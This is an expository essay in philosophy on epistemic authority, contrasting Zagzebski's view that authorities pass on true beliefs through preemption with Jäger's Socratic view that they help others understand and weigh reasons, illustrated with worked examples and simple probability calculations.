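# Epistemic authority as a source of understanding

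## What an epistemic authority is and what understanding is

An epistemic authority is a person or group whose better position on a subject gives someone else reason to rely on them about it. A doctor is an epistemic authority for most of her patients, and a parent is one for a small child stuck on arithmetic. Philosophers who study the social side of knowledge mostly agree that people depend on such authorities all the time, but disagree about what an authority should do for the people who rely on her. On one view she should give them true beliefs, while on rival views some or all authorities should help them understand.

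A cook who wants to make tuna tartare wrongly believes that the recipe has him bake the tuna for half an hour. A chef tells him not to bake it, and he takes her word for it. He has replaced a false belief with a true one, but he still understands little about the dish. Michel Croce's *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities* uses this case to illustrate an objection that Christoph Jäger raised against Linda Zagzebski, whose book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) explains an authority as someone who does better than oneself at getting the truth. The cook wanted to learn the recipe, and Croce thinks that he would therefore also have to hear that tartare is made with raw tuna, that one slices the tuna into strips or cubes, and that the sauce or salad varies with the cook's preferences.

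One can quibble that Croce just adds three more true beliefs, which the chef could quickly state. If the complaint is only that she said too little, a longer answer fixes it. The case has force if the cook gains something further by connecting these facts. Once he sees that tartare is a dish of raw fish, he can work out for himself why the oven is wrong, and that a frying pan would be wrong too, although nobody mentioned frying pans. This further gain is what the parties to the debate mean by understanding.

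### Who is an authority, and for whom

In this literature, epistemic authority is a relation rather than a rank that a person holds. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a survey of the debate, describes it as a relation between two people or groups with respect to a subject matter, a time and an epistemic good. An epistemic good is something worth having for the purposes of inquiry, such as true belief, knowledge or understanding.

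Whether someone is an epistemic authority depends on the person relying on her, the subject, the time and the epistemic good in question. Someone who can tell mushrooms apart may be an authority for me but not for you, if you have picked mushrooms all your life, and she may be no authority for me on the philosophy of religion. Time matters because people learn and forget, and because their judgment can fail. If a doctor whose advice was always sane tells a patient one morning to take 4,000 pills a day, the patient should stop treating her as his authority on medicine. The epistemic good matters because one person may know more about a subject while another understands it better, so which of them you should go to depends on whether you want knowledge or understanding.

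The gap between the two people also has to be the right size. In Jäger's example, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 78%, and nobody would normally call the first an authority for the second. If the gap is very large, the specialist may rely on background knowledge and technical vocabulary that the other person can't follow.

Does the relation hold because the authority really is better placed, or because the other person thinks so? Jäger separates the possibilities. On some accounts it is enough that a person believes someone to be in a substantially better position. Two people could then be authorities for each other on the same subject at the same time, each wrongly or rightly looking up to the other, and a charlatan with a following would be an authority for his followers. On purely objective accounts only the actual advantage counts, whatever anyone believes; Jäger calls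 a person who has it a de facto authority. A recognized authority is both. She is better placed, and the person who relies on her believes, truly, that she is. (The labels are slippery. In an earlier paper Jäger and a co-author used "de facto" for people whom others merely take for authorities, which is close to the reverse.)

Jäger prefers the accounts that require both because they exclude charlatans. He admits that they don't help with the practical problem that people often pick the wrong authorities, since a charlatan's followers also believe they have found a real one. Jäger then adds a version with a further condition, that the other person must correctly believe that the authority is able and prepared to help him reach his own epistemic goals, and that she can do so because of her better position. On that version, a brilliant recluse who is unwilling to help others is not an authority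 for anyone. The condition allows for many kinds of help, since a person's goal might be to get a quick correct answer or to see how a whole subject fits together.

An authority need not be an expert. By "expert" philosophers mean, roughly, a person with a high level of competence in a field, regardless of how she compares with the people around her; accounts differ on what the competence is for. Jäger and Malfatti (2020), in *The social fabric of understanding*, give the example of a child who takes a question about elementary mathematics to his schoolteacher. The teacher can help and is an epistemic authority for the child, though she is not an expert mathematician. In a similar example from Croce, a student who has taken one undergraduate course on contemporary literature from northern Europe can tell a friend who has never heard of any Baltic writer which ones matter.

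Not every expert is an authority for everyone, either. Two specialists in the same field who are about equally good are both experts, and each may be an authority for hundreds of other people, but neither is an authority for the other. Croce gives an example from football: José Mourinho is an expert in tactics regardless of whom he is talking to, and an authority for any amateur coach, but he might well not be one for his old mentor Louis van Gaal. The two classes overlap heavily. A virologist who advises the public in an epidemic, for example, belongs to both.

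The person who relies on an epistemic authority may be a layperson or a novice. A layperson, such as the typical patient with a cough, has little competence in the field, though not necessarily none, and need not want more. A novice, such as a first-year medical student, is a beginner who wants to become competent. Many writers, including Croce, use "novice" for both, and Jäger and Malfatti say they will often use the terms interchangeably. The distinction is worth keeping because a medical student needs more from a doctor than most patients do.

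Jäger divides the debate into four questions. The explication question is what makes someone an epistemic authority. The identification question is how people who are not authorities can tell who is. The deference question is what it involves to give an authority's view special weight. Much of the recent controversy here has been about preemption, the idea that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons on the matter rather than be added to them. The transmission question is which epistemic goods people can get from authorities, and how. The dispute over true belief and understanding is mainly about explication and transmission. It concerns whether helping others to understand is part of what makes someone an authority, and whether understanding can pass from one person to another by testimony, meaning one person's telling another that something is so, in speech or in writing.

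### What it is to understand a subject

A person who looks out of the window and sees rain knows that it is raining, even if he knows next to nothing about why it rains, what rain consists of or when it will stop. This example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), shows two ways in which knowledge and understanding seem to differ. Understanding usually takes more work to get than knowledge, which can be easy to come by. Knowledge can also come in isolated pieces, while the objects of understanding, such as quantum mechanics or the American Civil War, have parts that connect.

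The verb "understand" has several uses. Jäger and Malfatti list understanding that a mushroom is toxic, why a house burnt down, how to operate a chain saw, and understanding a subject such as climate change or US politics. The first hardly differs from knowledge; as Croce says, understanding that the notebook is broken is not much more than knowing that it is. Understanding a subject, which philosophers call objectual understanding, is the kind that matters for the debate about authorities.

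Knowing why something is so lies somewhere in between. If you learn from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides, you seem to know why the tides rise and fall. But the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who gives this example, would expect you to keep asking questions, such as why there is usually more than one high tide a day, until you had some grasp of how the cause produces the effect. Jäger and Malfatti concede that the border between such knowledge and understanding is not sharp, because understanding even a single event requires seeing how its explanation connects with other things in the same area.

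Jäger briefly characterizes understanding as grasping the systematic connections between the elements of a complex whole. When the subject is a contested thesis, these elements include the reasons for and against it, and he thinks people understand the thesis better as they come to appreciate how much weight each reason carries.

Understanding depends largely on grasping connections, which means seeing them for oneself rather than just having the information that they exist. Elgin and others explain the difference by what grasping lets a person do. A car mechanic who understands how engines work can make sense of an engine she has never seen before and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Somebody who has memorized the manual for a single engine may be lost when faced with a different one.

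The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how turning the pedals drives a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken. An authority's fluent explanation can therefore leave a listener with the feeling of understanding and little more.

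Understanding comes in degrees, and Croce compares people's understanding along three dimensions, which he takes from Catherine Elgin's *Understanding and The Facts* (2007).

Understanding of a truth is broader when that truth fits into a more comprehensive set of beliefs. In Croce's example, a student believes that George W. Bush sent troops to Iraq to depose Saddam Hussein. His history teacher says that Iraq's oil was also a reason. The student now has a wider account of the war that still includes his old belief.

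The depth of understanding depends on how closely the beliefs are connected. A deeper understanding contains more propositions about the subject, or more nontrivial inferences between them. For example, two cooks may both know that tartare is raw and that the tuna should be very fresh. If one of them also sees that freshness matters so much because there is no cooking to kill anything harmful in the fish, his understanding is deeper.

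To grasp the significance of a truth, a person must appreciate what it matters for, not just recognize that it is true. A cook might know that the tuna in a dish is raw and that this restaurant serves it with avocado, but treat the two facts as equally important. Another cook sees that cooking the tuna would make it a different dish, while the avocado is a matter of taste.

The three do not always go together. A person may have a broader view of a subject while a colleague who has worked for years on one part of it has a deeper one. This is another reason why it makes little sense to ask who is the authority on something without asking for whom and for what.

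### Whether understanding is a kind of knowledge

The quibble about the chef applies here too, because the teacher in Croce's history lesson does supply one more belief. Croce thinks that understanding a subject is more than having a larger stock of true beliefs about it, and he relies on Elgin and Jonathan Kvanvig for the reasons. He says that if someone rejected those reasons, his account of authority would look redundant, though not false.

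Philosophers have disagreed for some time about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, observed that philosophers of science had rarely doubted that it is, while nearly every major epistemologist who had thought hard about the question denied it. Some epistemologists now defend the claim that understanding is knowledge. Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, argues that to understand something as well as possible is to have fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge of it, and that a person's degree of understanding depends on how close they come to this ideal. How close they must come before we say without qualification that they understand it depends on the context. Primary school teachers discussing exam results may say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, but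 a committee hiring a professor of biology would not. Paulina Sliwa defends a similar reduction of understanding to knowledge, focusing on knowing why.

Kvanvig, by contrast, thinks a person can understand a subject even when he got the information by luck. He agrees that understanding requires truth (apart from some errors on peripheral points), but he thinks its distinctive feature is how a person fits pieces of information together, which can be done well wherever the pieces came from. He imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every error in an error-filled history book about the Comanche into a truth. The reader doesn't know these things, because he is right only by luck, but Kvanvig thinks he may still understand the subject.

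Kelp replies by comparing a biologist with the founder of a sect. The biologist develops a theory of a phenomenon through careful research. The founder makes up a theory and the data for it, out of superstition and self-interest, and by an incredible coincidence ends up with exactly the same beliefs. On Kvanvig's account, as Kelp reads it, how well someone understands depends on how coherent and informative their beliefs are, so the two understand the phenomenon equally well. Kelp finds this plainly wrong, and many readers will agree. But the argument rests on that intuition, and someone who credits the lucky reader with understanding may credit the founder too. Empirical studies of how people judge such lucky cases have given mixed results.

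Elgin (2023) goes further than Kvanvig, arguing in *An Anatomy of Understanding* that a person's understanding of a subject can't consist only of true beliefs, because science gives us understanding through models, idealizations and distortions. A physicist who treats gas molecules as points without size says something false about them but understands gases better as a result. If Elgin is right, someone who judges authorities only by how many truths they pass on will sometimes underrate those who explain best.

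This dispute matters less for the theory of authority than one might expect. Jäger and Malfatti hold that if understanding does not reduce to true belief or knowledge, then accounts on which authorities only transmit beliefs cannot explain how authorities so often produce understanding in others. They add that even if it does reduce, an authority can do far more for someone than pass on single beliefs. Kelp's own account supports this second point. He says that a person who has learned every fact about some phenomenon, each by testimony from a different source, but has never put the facts together does not understand it very well. So a defender of Kelp's view can agree that the cook, with his one correct belief about the oven, is still missing something, and can add that he needs more knowledge, better connected.

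## The view that authorities exist to pass on true beliefs

On one view, an epistemic authority's job is to give people true beliefs. On this view, the chef did her job, and the cook was right to defer to her. He adopted her belief because she was better placed to judge.

Few philosophers state the view this baldly. Critics usually have in mind Linda Zagzebski's account, but she was mainly asking when it is rational to believe something on another person's authority. Her main answer is about getting the truth, though, and Jäger and Croce both think it leaves out understanding. Much of the view's appeal comes from an older argument by John Hardwig.

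### How little anyone can check

Hardwig begins *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car keeps stalling because the carburetor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He calls the list virtually endless, and anyone could write a similar one.

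A person could collect the evidence himself for some of the beliefs he takes from authorities, but not for most of them. As Almassi (2007) explains in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, the world is too big and one person's time and intellect are too limited. Someone who spent ten years learning to judge the evidence on smoking would still have to trust a mechanic about a carburetor.

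Hardwig concludes that it would be a mistake to insist on working everything out alone, because his beliefs would then be "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational". He can be reasonably sure that the people he relies on know more than he does, so relying on them is the responsible choice.

He also holds that a person who believes something on testimony has no evidence for it. Almassi disagrees, and thinks that a layperson has a kind of evidence if they have good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for the belief. On both accounts the layperson lacks the expert's reasons, and may correctly believe that smoking causes cancer without knowing how it does.

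All this is a reason to rely on others in general, but a layperson still needs to know whom to rely on and what to do with his own reasons when an authority contradicts them.

### Zagzebski's account of authority

Zagzebski tries to defend belief on authority against the modern assumption that each person is the final authority over himself. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) explains that she argues from premises a friend of autonomy can accept, so she starts with trust in oneself. Nobody can check that his own eyes, memory and reasoning are reliable without using them, so everyone has to trust them. Other people have the same kind of faculties, so consistency requires some trust in theirs, enough that someone else's belief is always a weak reason to share it. A careful person will also notice that some people are more likely than he is to get the truth about certain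 subjects.

In *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski defines my authority as a person who acts as I would if I were more conscientious, or simply more successful at getting the truth. By conscientiousness she means using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. The authority is something like an improved version of oneself. The chef does what the cook would do if he were better at finding out about tartare. Zagzebski says that one lets the authority "stand in for me", a phrase McMyler (2014) quotes in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*.

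Zagzebski's account has two main theses, which she adapts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz thought of political authority as a service. A legitimate authority issues directives that help people act better on reasons that already apply to them than they would by following their own judgment. Zagzebski thinks an epistemic authority does something similar for a person who wants the truth.

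According to the first justification thesis, another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what she believes than by trying to figure it out myself. A layperson can make this judgment without being able to assess the question, because he only needs to assess who is more likely to be right, which is often much easier. Someone who can't read X-rays can usually tell that the radiologist reads them better than he does.

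The comparison is only with the layperson's own efforts, and Zagzebski recognizes that this isn't enough, because the other person may not be very likely to get the truth either. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren imagines ignorant Al, who knows that he would very probably get some question wrong and that sophomore Sue would do only slightly better. If Al adopts Sue's belief and someone asks how he knows, he can hardly reply that his other methods are even worse. Keren would add the condition that the layperson must have grounds for thinking that the authority has good reasons for her belief. Zagzebski could accept this condition without giving up much of her view.

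In her second justification thesis, the test is whether a belief will survive the person's own careful reflection. This is a little closer to understanding, since such a belief has to fit with the other things he thinks. But he still takes beliefs from the authority because the authority is better at arriving at them.

The preemption thesis is about how to defer. The fact that an authority believes something is a reason for me to believe it that replaces my other relevant reasons, and is not simply added to them. Croce gives the example of a patient who goes to the doctor about a cough and learns that acid reflux is causing it. Suppose the patient had blamed a cold, because everyone at his office has one. If he preempts, he believes it's reflux because the doctor does, without weighing his coworkers' colds against the doctor's opinion.

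Reviewers of the book asked what happens to the reasons that the authority's belief replaces. Zagzebski (2017) answers in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that they don't disappear and one doesn't ignore them, because they remain reasons for other beliefs outside the authority's scope. The patient still has every reason to think that his colleagues are ill and that he might catch something, but he stops using those facts to decide what is causing this cough.

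An authority on this account need not say anything. In one of Zagzebski's examples, someone who wants to attend a lecture but isn't sure of the room follows a group he knows is going there. He treats their belief about the location as authoritative. This is belief transfer, in which a person adopts a belief because an authority holds it or has stated it, though here the group isn't trying to transfer anything and helps him only by being right. McMyler doubts that this is authority at all, since the group hasn't told the man anything, and Zagzebski agrees that the authority of testimony is stronger and involves a relationship between two people. But she still counts the weaker kind as authority, and even allows that a GPS can be authoritative for a driver.

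### The track-record argument

Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should replace a layperson's reasons, though it seems more natural to give the belief a lot of weight and keep the reasons as well. Her argument comes from Raz, who considered someone deciding whether to sell some shares. All this person knows about his financial adviser is that she is more likely than he is to make the right decision.

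The argument is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a layperson answers yes-or-no questions in some field correctly 60% of the time, and an authority 90% of the time. If he adopts her answer on every question, he is right 90% of the time too. Now suppose he goes by his own judgment on a random fifth of the questions, and is right on those at his usual rate. His score is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84,

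or 84%. He does much better than he would alone, and worse than if he had always followed her. A smaller share of overrides does less damage, but any share does some, because each question he takes back swaps a 90% chance of being right for a 60% chance. Giving her opinion heavy weight and his own a little doesn't help. If his own opinion sometimes tips the balance, he loses by it, and if it never does, his answers are the same as if he had left it out.

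The argument assumes that the layperson's overrides are unrelated to the authority's errors. In Raz's example, the investor knows nothing about his adviser except that she is better. The result changes if the layperson can tell when the authority errs. Suppose he overrides her on ten questions in a hundred, and she is wrong on six of those ten. He then gains six right answers and loses four, and his score rises to 92%. On yes-or-no questions, overriding her raises his expected score whenever she is more likely to be wrong than right on the ones he picks.

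A layperson can sometimes tell that an authority is wrong. Jäger discusses an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson who looks on a clear evening at the right time and sees no comet has good reason to think the astronomer made a mistake. But most people override authorities because they disagree with them, and disagreement alone is weak evidence that the authority is wrong. If the two people in the invented case make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 42 of every 100 questions, and the authority will be right on 36 of those. So when the layperson feels sure that she is wrong and has no other evidence, the odds are still six to one that she is right. I think this is the best argument for deference.

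Keren objects to moving the argument from shares to beliefs. The investor must either sell or not sell, but a person wondering what to believe can also suspend judgment. If the layperson does so whenever he and the authority disagree, he holds only 4 false beliefs per hundred questions, against 10 if he always follows her. Croce replies that Keren underestimates the loss of true beliefs, and in the invented case the layperson's true beliefs fall from 90 to 54. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too, and that one should follow the authority in this as well. She grants that someone who hates falsehood more than he loves truth could reasonably withhold belief more often.

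### Reasons the authority lacks

The same numbers give a reason to hesitate about preemption. When the layperson and the authority agree, they are right on 54 questions out of 58, or 93%, and when they disagree she is right 86% of the time. He should adopt her answer in both cases, as Raz's argument requires. But he apparently has grounds to be a little more confident when they agree, and he can use those grounds only if he still gives his own opinion some weight.

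That calculation holds only if his opinion adds some information to hers. Suppose a man thinks he sees a red cardinal in a tree, isn't quite sure, and asks a passing ornithologist, who says that it is one. Jäger objected that under the preemption thesis the man would have to stop basing his belief on what he saw, even though he had seen correctly. Zagzebski replied that the man can see nothing about the bird that the ornithologist hasn't already noticed, so he would be wrong to think that adding his reasons to hers makes the belief any safer. This is a good reply when the authority is a specialist looking at the same thing, because she has usually taken the layperson's reasons into account and weighed them better than he could.

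Croce changed the example so that the reply no longer fits. The man has lost his glasses. He hears a song that he takes to be a red cardinal's, and asks his sister whether that is the bird in the tree. She doesn't know what a red cardinal sounds like, but she can see a brilliant red bird with a red mask, and tells him that it is one. She is better placed than he is, so it is rational for him to defer to her. But the song gives him a good reason that she doesn't have, and the song and the sighting together support the belief better than the sighting alone. Croce concludes that it would be irrational for the man to stop relying on the song. Croce keeps a weaker thesis, that a layperson should preempt when he disagrees with an authority, or when he agrees with her and can suppose that her reasons include his.

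It is often hard to know whether authorities do pass on true beliefs. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, he proposed to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense and said that 5,500 feet was enough and that he should go another way. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane without a word and took off. Bocheński eventually followed.

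He may well have flown the better route, but he learned nothing about what was wrong with his calculations, if anything was. This is where the objection bears on understanding. The man who recognizes the song has connected, for himself, the sound he hears with the kind of bird that makes it. If he now believes that there is a cardinal in the tree only because his sister says so, he no longer holds the belief for the one reason he had grasped himself. The same is true of the man who met the ornithologist. Even if Zagzebski is right that his reasons make the belief no more likely to be true, they are still his own grounds for thinking it true, and he would need something like them to understand why it is. Her reply addresses the worry about truth but not this worry about understanding.

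### Opinionated apprentices

Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, raises a different objection to preemption. He points out that some people, such as advanced students and interns, are neither experts nor laypeople. They are close to being experts and far more reliable than most of us. He calls them epistemic apprentices.

Fiona goes to the hospital with a sore foot, and a test will show whether she has Condition A or Condition B. Irene, a talented intern, and Phyllis, an expert physician, examine the same evidence independently. Irene tells Fiona that she has Condition A, and then Phyllis tells her the same. In a second case, Fiona sees only Phyllis, who gives the same diagnosis. Leonard thinks that Fiona should be at least slightly more confident in the first case, since two competent people reached the same diagnosis. But defenders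 of preemption hold that only an authority's word replaces other reasons, and that an apprentice's word is ordinary evidence. On their view, Phyllis's diagnosis replaces Irene's, so Fiona has exactly as much reason to believe it as if she had seen only Phyllis.

Leonard allows that counting Irene as an authority too would solve the first case, if the reasons two authorities give can add up. But he then supposes that Fiona is also an apprentice in medicine, as good as Irene, and that she has studied the results and also thinks it's Condition A. Because Irene is now Fiona's equal, she is not an authority for her, so Phyllis's word replaces both of their opinions and the problem returns. The same happens on Zagzebski's account, where an authority need not be an expert but must still be better placed than the person relying on her.

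Another defence is that an authority's word replaces only the reasons against what she says, so Irene's agreement would still count. Leonard answers with a case in which Irene says Condition B and Phyllis, having heard her, sticks to Condition A. Fiona should surely be a little less confident in Condition A than if she had heard from Phyllis alone, but on this proposal Irene's dissent would not count.

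A defender might say instead that the disagreement temporarily stops Phyllis from being an authority. That would happen if she prescribed an absurd number of pills, like the doctor in the earlier example, because Fiona would then have good evidence that Phyllis's judgment had gone badly wrong. An intern's dissent is much weaker evidence. It should make Fiona think Phyllis slightly less reliable, but still easily reliable enough to be an expert. And if the mere possibility of a mistake were enough to remove a doctor's authority, no fallible doctor would ever be an authority.

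Leonard doesn't say how much Fiona's confidence should change. To use invented numbers again, if Phyllis is right 90% of the time and Irene 80%, and their mistakes are independent, Phyllis is right 97% of the time when they agree and 69% when they don't. Both doctors are reading the same test, so their mistakes probably overlap and the real shifts would be smaller, though rarely zero.

I think the argument is weaker than it looks, however, because Leonard stipulates that Phyllis hears Irene's verdict before giving her own. A sensible physician would be slightly surer of her diagnosis after a good intern had reached it independently, and slightly less sure after the intern had reached a different one. So if Fiona adopts Phyllis's degree of confidence along with her diagnosis, Fiona's confidence will move in the right direction without her weighing anything herself. If Phyllis had not heard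 from Irene, Fiona would have evidence that Phyllis hadn't considered, and by Leonard's own account of the view, Phyllis's word would then no longer replace that evidence. A practical difficulty remains, since doctors usually give a diagnosis without saying how sure they are, and a patient may not know how confident to be.

Leonard prefers to treat authorities as advisors. On this view, everyone's testimony is evidence, an authority's is much better evidence than an apprentice's, and the hearer weighs all of it together. This handles his cases well. But it gives Fiona the same kind of thing as preemption does, a well-supported belief that she has Condition A. Nobody in any of the cases tells her what Condition A is or why it makes her foot hurt.

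### Where understanding fits in

Croce notes that Zagzebski takes no stand on whether her account of authority over belief also applies to understanding. He also mentions a possible defense of her: authorities as she conceives them respond to a person's needs, so a chef who saw that the cook wanted to learn the dish would explain the whole recipe. That seems right about a good chef. But the only reason the first justification thesis gives the cook to believe the chef's explanation is that her beliefs are more likely to be true than his. He could believe every sentence of it for that reason without seeing how the sentences fit together.

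Zagzebski's remarks on understanding are mostly about its limits. In her view, people can rationally take moral beliefs from authorities in the same way as other beliefs, but they can't get moral understanding from the authorities' testimony, although other people can aid it.

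## Jäger's view that authorities help others reason

Jäger thinks that the kind of help Zagzebski allows for in moral matters is a large part of what authorities offer people on many other subjects. He first argued for this in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), an article about Zagzebski's book.

Jäger calls the view that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons "Hobbesian", presumably after Thomas Hobbes, who wanted subjects to let a sovereign settle public disputes for them. Jäger prefers a "Socratic" approach, in which an authority still gives people reason to share her beliefs but also helps them see how good their own reasons are. For example, a history teacher who tells a student that the letter he relies on is a forgery gives him a reason to trust one of his own reasons less. Jäger calls reasons of this kind higher-order reasons,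 and thinks that people need them to sort out the considerations for and against a view.

### The argument from understanding

The argument, as Croce summarizes it, starts from the claim that in philosophy, politics, religion and scientific research, a person who disagrees with an authority usually wants to understand the subject better, and wouldn't be content just to swap his belief for hers. For example, a student might believe that nobody has free will, mainly because of an experiment in which brain activity began before people were aware of deciding to move a finger. If he learned that a philosopher he admires believes in free will, he would want to know what she makes of the experiment, even if he changed his mind on the spot.

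On Jäger's account, people understand a question better as they become more aware of how much each reason weighs. Suppose the philosopher tells the student that the experiment was about pointless finger movements, so it shows little about decisions people think over. She adds that an older argument he had ignored, from the laws of nature, is much harder to answer. The student may still believe that nobody has free will, but he understands the question better because he no longer gives his weakest reason the most weight.

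If the student instead believes in free will only because the philosopher does, the experiment no longer affects his belief. He has no need to find out what was wrong with it, and if a friend brings it up, he can only say that the philosopher disagrees.

Jäger also describes an authority who changes her mind. A person believes something for his own reasons, but gives it up when she tells him the opposite. Later she comes to accept his original view, partly because of the same reasons he had. If he lets her belief replace his reasons each time, he ends up with his original belief, but now holds it only because she does. He is not allowed to rely on his own reasons again, even if he knows that they helped convince her.

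A defender of Zagzebski can deny that replacing one's reasons means losing understanding. On her account the replaced reasons don't disappear, so the student could believe in free will on the philosopher's word and still study the arguments and learn how strong each one is. Jäger's own principle ties understanding to awareness of how much weight the reasons have, and a person can have this awareness without basing his belief on those reasons. Someone who believes a theorem because every mathematician accepts it may later work through the proof. He then understands the proof, even if he would still cite the mathematicians to explain why he is so sure.

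So replacing one's reasons doesn't strictly prevent understanding, but it takes away the most common motive for seeking it, which is to find out whether one was right. Oddly, it also requires a student who sees for himself that an argument is good to stop that argument from influencing the belief it supports. Jäger doubts that people can do this with reasons they remember and still think are good.

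The principle that understanding is awareness of the weight of reasons also has a gap. A falling barometer is a strong reason to expect a storm, but it doesn't explain the storm. A sailor might know exactly how much weight to give the barometer, the clouds and the forecast, and so be good at judging whether a storm is coming, but not understand storms because he has no idea what causes them. The principle works best for contested theses like the one about free will, where understanding the question largely means understanding the arguments.

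### What teachers want from their pupils

In his later survey of the debate, Jäger adds that schoolteachers and professors often don't want their pupils to replace their own reasons with the teacher's view. They want pupils to see where they go wrong and why, and where they are right.

Suppose a pupil adds a half and a third and gets two fifths, and the teacher tells him that the answer is five sixths. If he just takes her word for it, he will write down five sixths and get the next sum wrong. She would rather he noticed that two fifths is less than a half, so he has made a number smaller by adding to it. That gives him a reason of his own to distrust his method of adding the tops and the bottoms. She can then show him that he was right to add the tops but must first rewrite the fractions so that the bottoms match.

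Teachers are a favourable example, however. Schools employ them to improve their pupils' reasoning, so they care about it. A pharmacist who warns a customer not to take two medicines together doesn't usually mind if the customer drops his own theory about them and does as she says. Jäger limits his claim to many situations, and he allows that replacing one's reasons may be appropriate for someone who is completely clueless and knows the authority to be highly reliable. The teacher example supports the claim that helping others reason is one proper job for an authority, but not that every authority has this job.

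Authorities may also gain from these exchanges. The philosopher Sarah Wright argued that the replacement view would make authorities closed-minded, because an authority who applied it to herself would let her own belief replace everyone else's reasons. Jäger thinks this goes too far, since nothing in the view stops an authority from learning from her equals and superiors. But he thinks Wright has a point about learning from people who know less. A cosmologist need not listen to laypeople's ideas about life in outer space, but in philosophy, politics or religion, a student's naive question can help a teacher notice a gap in her own thinking that she had stopped seeing.

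### Whether a Socratic authority needs the answer

The 2015 article defines the kind of authority Jäger has in mind, and Croce quotes the definition at length. A Socratic authority for a person in some field has a higher ratio of true to false beliefs in that field than the person does. She is also better at assessing evidence, reasons and methods, and she can communicate these insights to others. She is therefore a source of understanding as well as of true beliefs.

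In his survey, Jäger describes Socratic authorities a little differently. He says they help people by introducing them to new reasons and showing them how to rearrange the old ones. On his account, they typically won't pass on knowledge of the answer, because they may lack it themselves, as Plato's Socrates often claimed to. Jäger calls this an inquirer model of authority.

Someone without the answer can have a better record of true beliefs because the definition compares ratios of true to false beliefs, and a person with few beliefs can have a very good ratio. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates questions Euthyphro, who is sure that he knows what piety is. Suppose Euthyphro holds a hundred beliefs about piety, sixty of them true. Socrates holds only ten, nine of them true, and has no belief about what piety is. Socrates has nine true beliefs for each false one and Euthyphro has one and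 a half, so Socrates meets the condition although he can't answer the question they are discussing. His nine true beliefs may be modest ones, such as the belief that Euthyphro's latest definition is wrong.

This works only if ratios are what matter. In the same article, Jäger describes an authority as someone who succeeds more often in attaining the truth. If that means having more true beliefs, Euthyphro does better, with sixty to Socrates' nine. Croce finds it plausible to consider only beliefs central to the subject and ask who has more true ones or a better ratio. That would make it harder for Socrates to qualify, since nothing is more central to the subject of piety than what piety is.

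Jäger's principle about the weight of reasons also limits how much someone can understand about a question without having an answer to it. A person who knew exactly how much every available reason weighed would normally know which answer the reasons favoured. So if she has no answer, either the reasons are evenly balanced or too weak to settle the question, or she has not finished weighing them. In the second case, she can help another person only because she has got further than they have. It is therefore easy to imagine a Socratic authority without an answer in philosophy or religion, but someone with no view on whether smoking causes lung cancer would be a poor guide to the evidence.

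### Putting a person's views in order

Jäger and Malfatti later gave a fuller account of what an authority improves when she improves someone's understanding. They start from Elgin's view that people understand a subject by bringing their thinking about it into reflective equilibrium. John Rawls coined the term, but the idea goes back to Nelson Goodman, who held that we justify particular inferences by showing that they agree with general principles, and justify the principles by showing that they agree with the inferences we actually make.

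Elgin applies the idea to everything a person brings to a subject, including beliefs, methods, standards of evidence, and aims. These are in equilibrium when they are consistent, support one another, and are reasonable in light of one another. Consistency alone isn't enough, because someone's beliefs about trash collection and about Napoleon may be consistent but unrelated. Equilibrium also comes in degrees. Jäger and Malfatti compare it to a tightrope walker, who may struggle and still keep her balance.

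A person has to begin with whatever he is already inclined to accept, which may include prejudices and superstitions, and revise from there. This is hard because some contradictions are difficult to spot, and a person who finds one may not know which claim to give up. Often he should keep both but narrow one, for example by restricting a rule to the cases it was made for.

Jäger and Malfatti distinguish the ways this can go wrong by asking whether a person's views are in balance and whether he is aware of it. He may know that his views conflict but have no idea what to change. He may not have noticed the conflict because he has never examined his views. Or he may have examined them and wrongly concluded that they fit together, which Jäger and Malfatti call an illusion of balance. People can also think their views conflict when they don't.

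In the flamingo example, the person has noticed a conflict. A man walking along the Swiss shore of Lake Constance in December sees what looks like a flock of wild flamingos, but he has good reason to believe that no wild flamingos live that far north in Europe. He calls the local ornithological society and asks whether the birds might have escaped from a zoo. The ornithologist tells him a wild flock has recently settled at the lake. The birds have no tags, there is no zoo nearby, and the society's experts think climate change has made the winters mild enough for flamingos.

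If she had only told him that they were wild flamingos, he would have had a true belief and still been puzzled. Her longer answer shows him that he can trust his eyes and was right that flamingos had not lived there before, but was wrong to assume that the lake was still too cold for them. He also connects the birds with the changing climate, which he knew about but had not thought of in this context. This example avoids the problem with the barometer, because the man learns why the flamingos are there as well as how strong the evidence is.

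Euthyphro suffers from an illusion of balance, since he doesn't notice that his views about piety conflict. He tells Socrates confidently what piety is, and Socrates draws out the consequences of each answer until Euthyphro complains that their arguments won't stay put. Euthyphro then leaves, promising to continue another time. Jäger and Malfatti count this questioning as help, since a person who thinks his views are in order won't try to improve them. But Euthyphro has only become aware of the conflict. If he never comes back, it is hard to see how he understands piety any better, though he may understand his own limits better.

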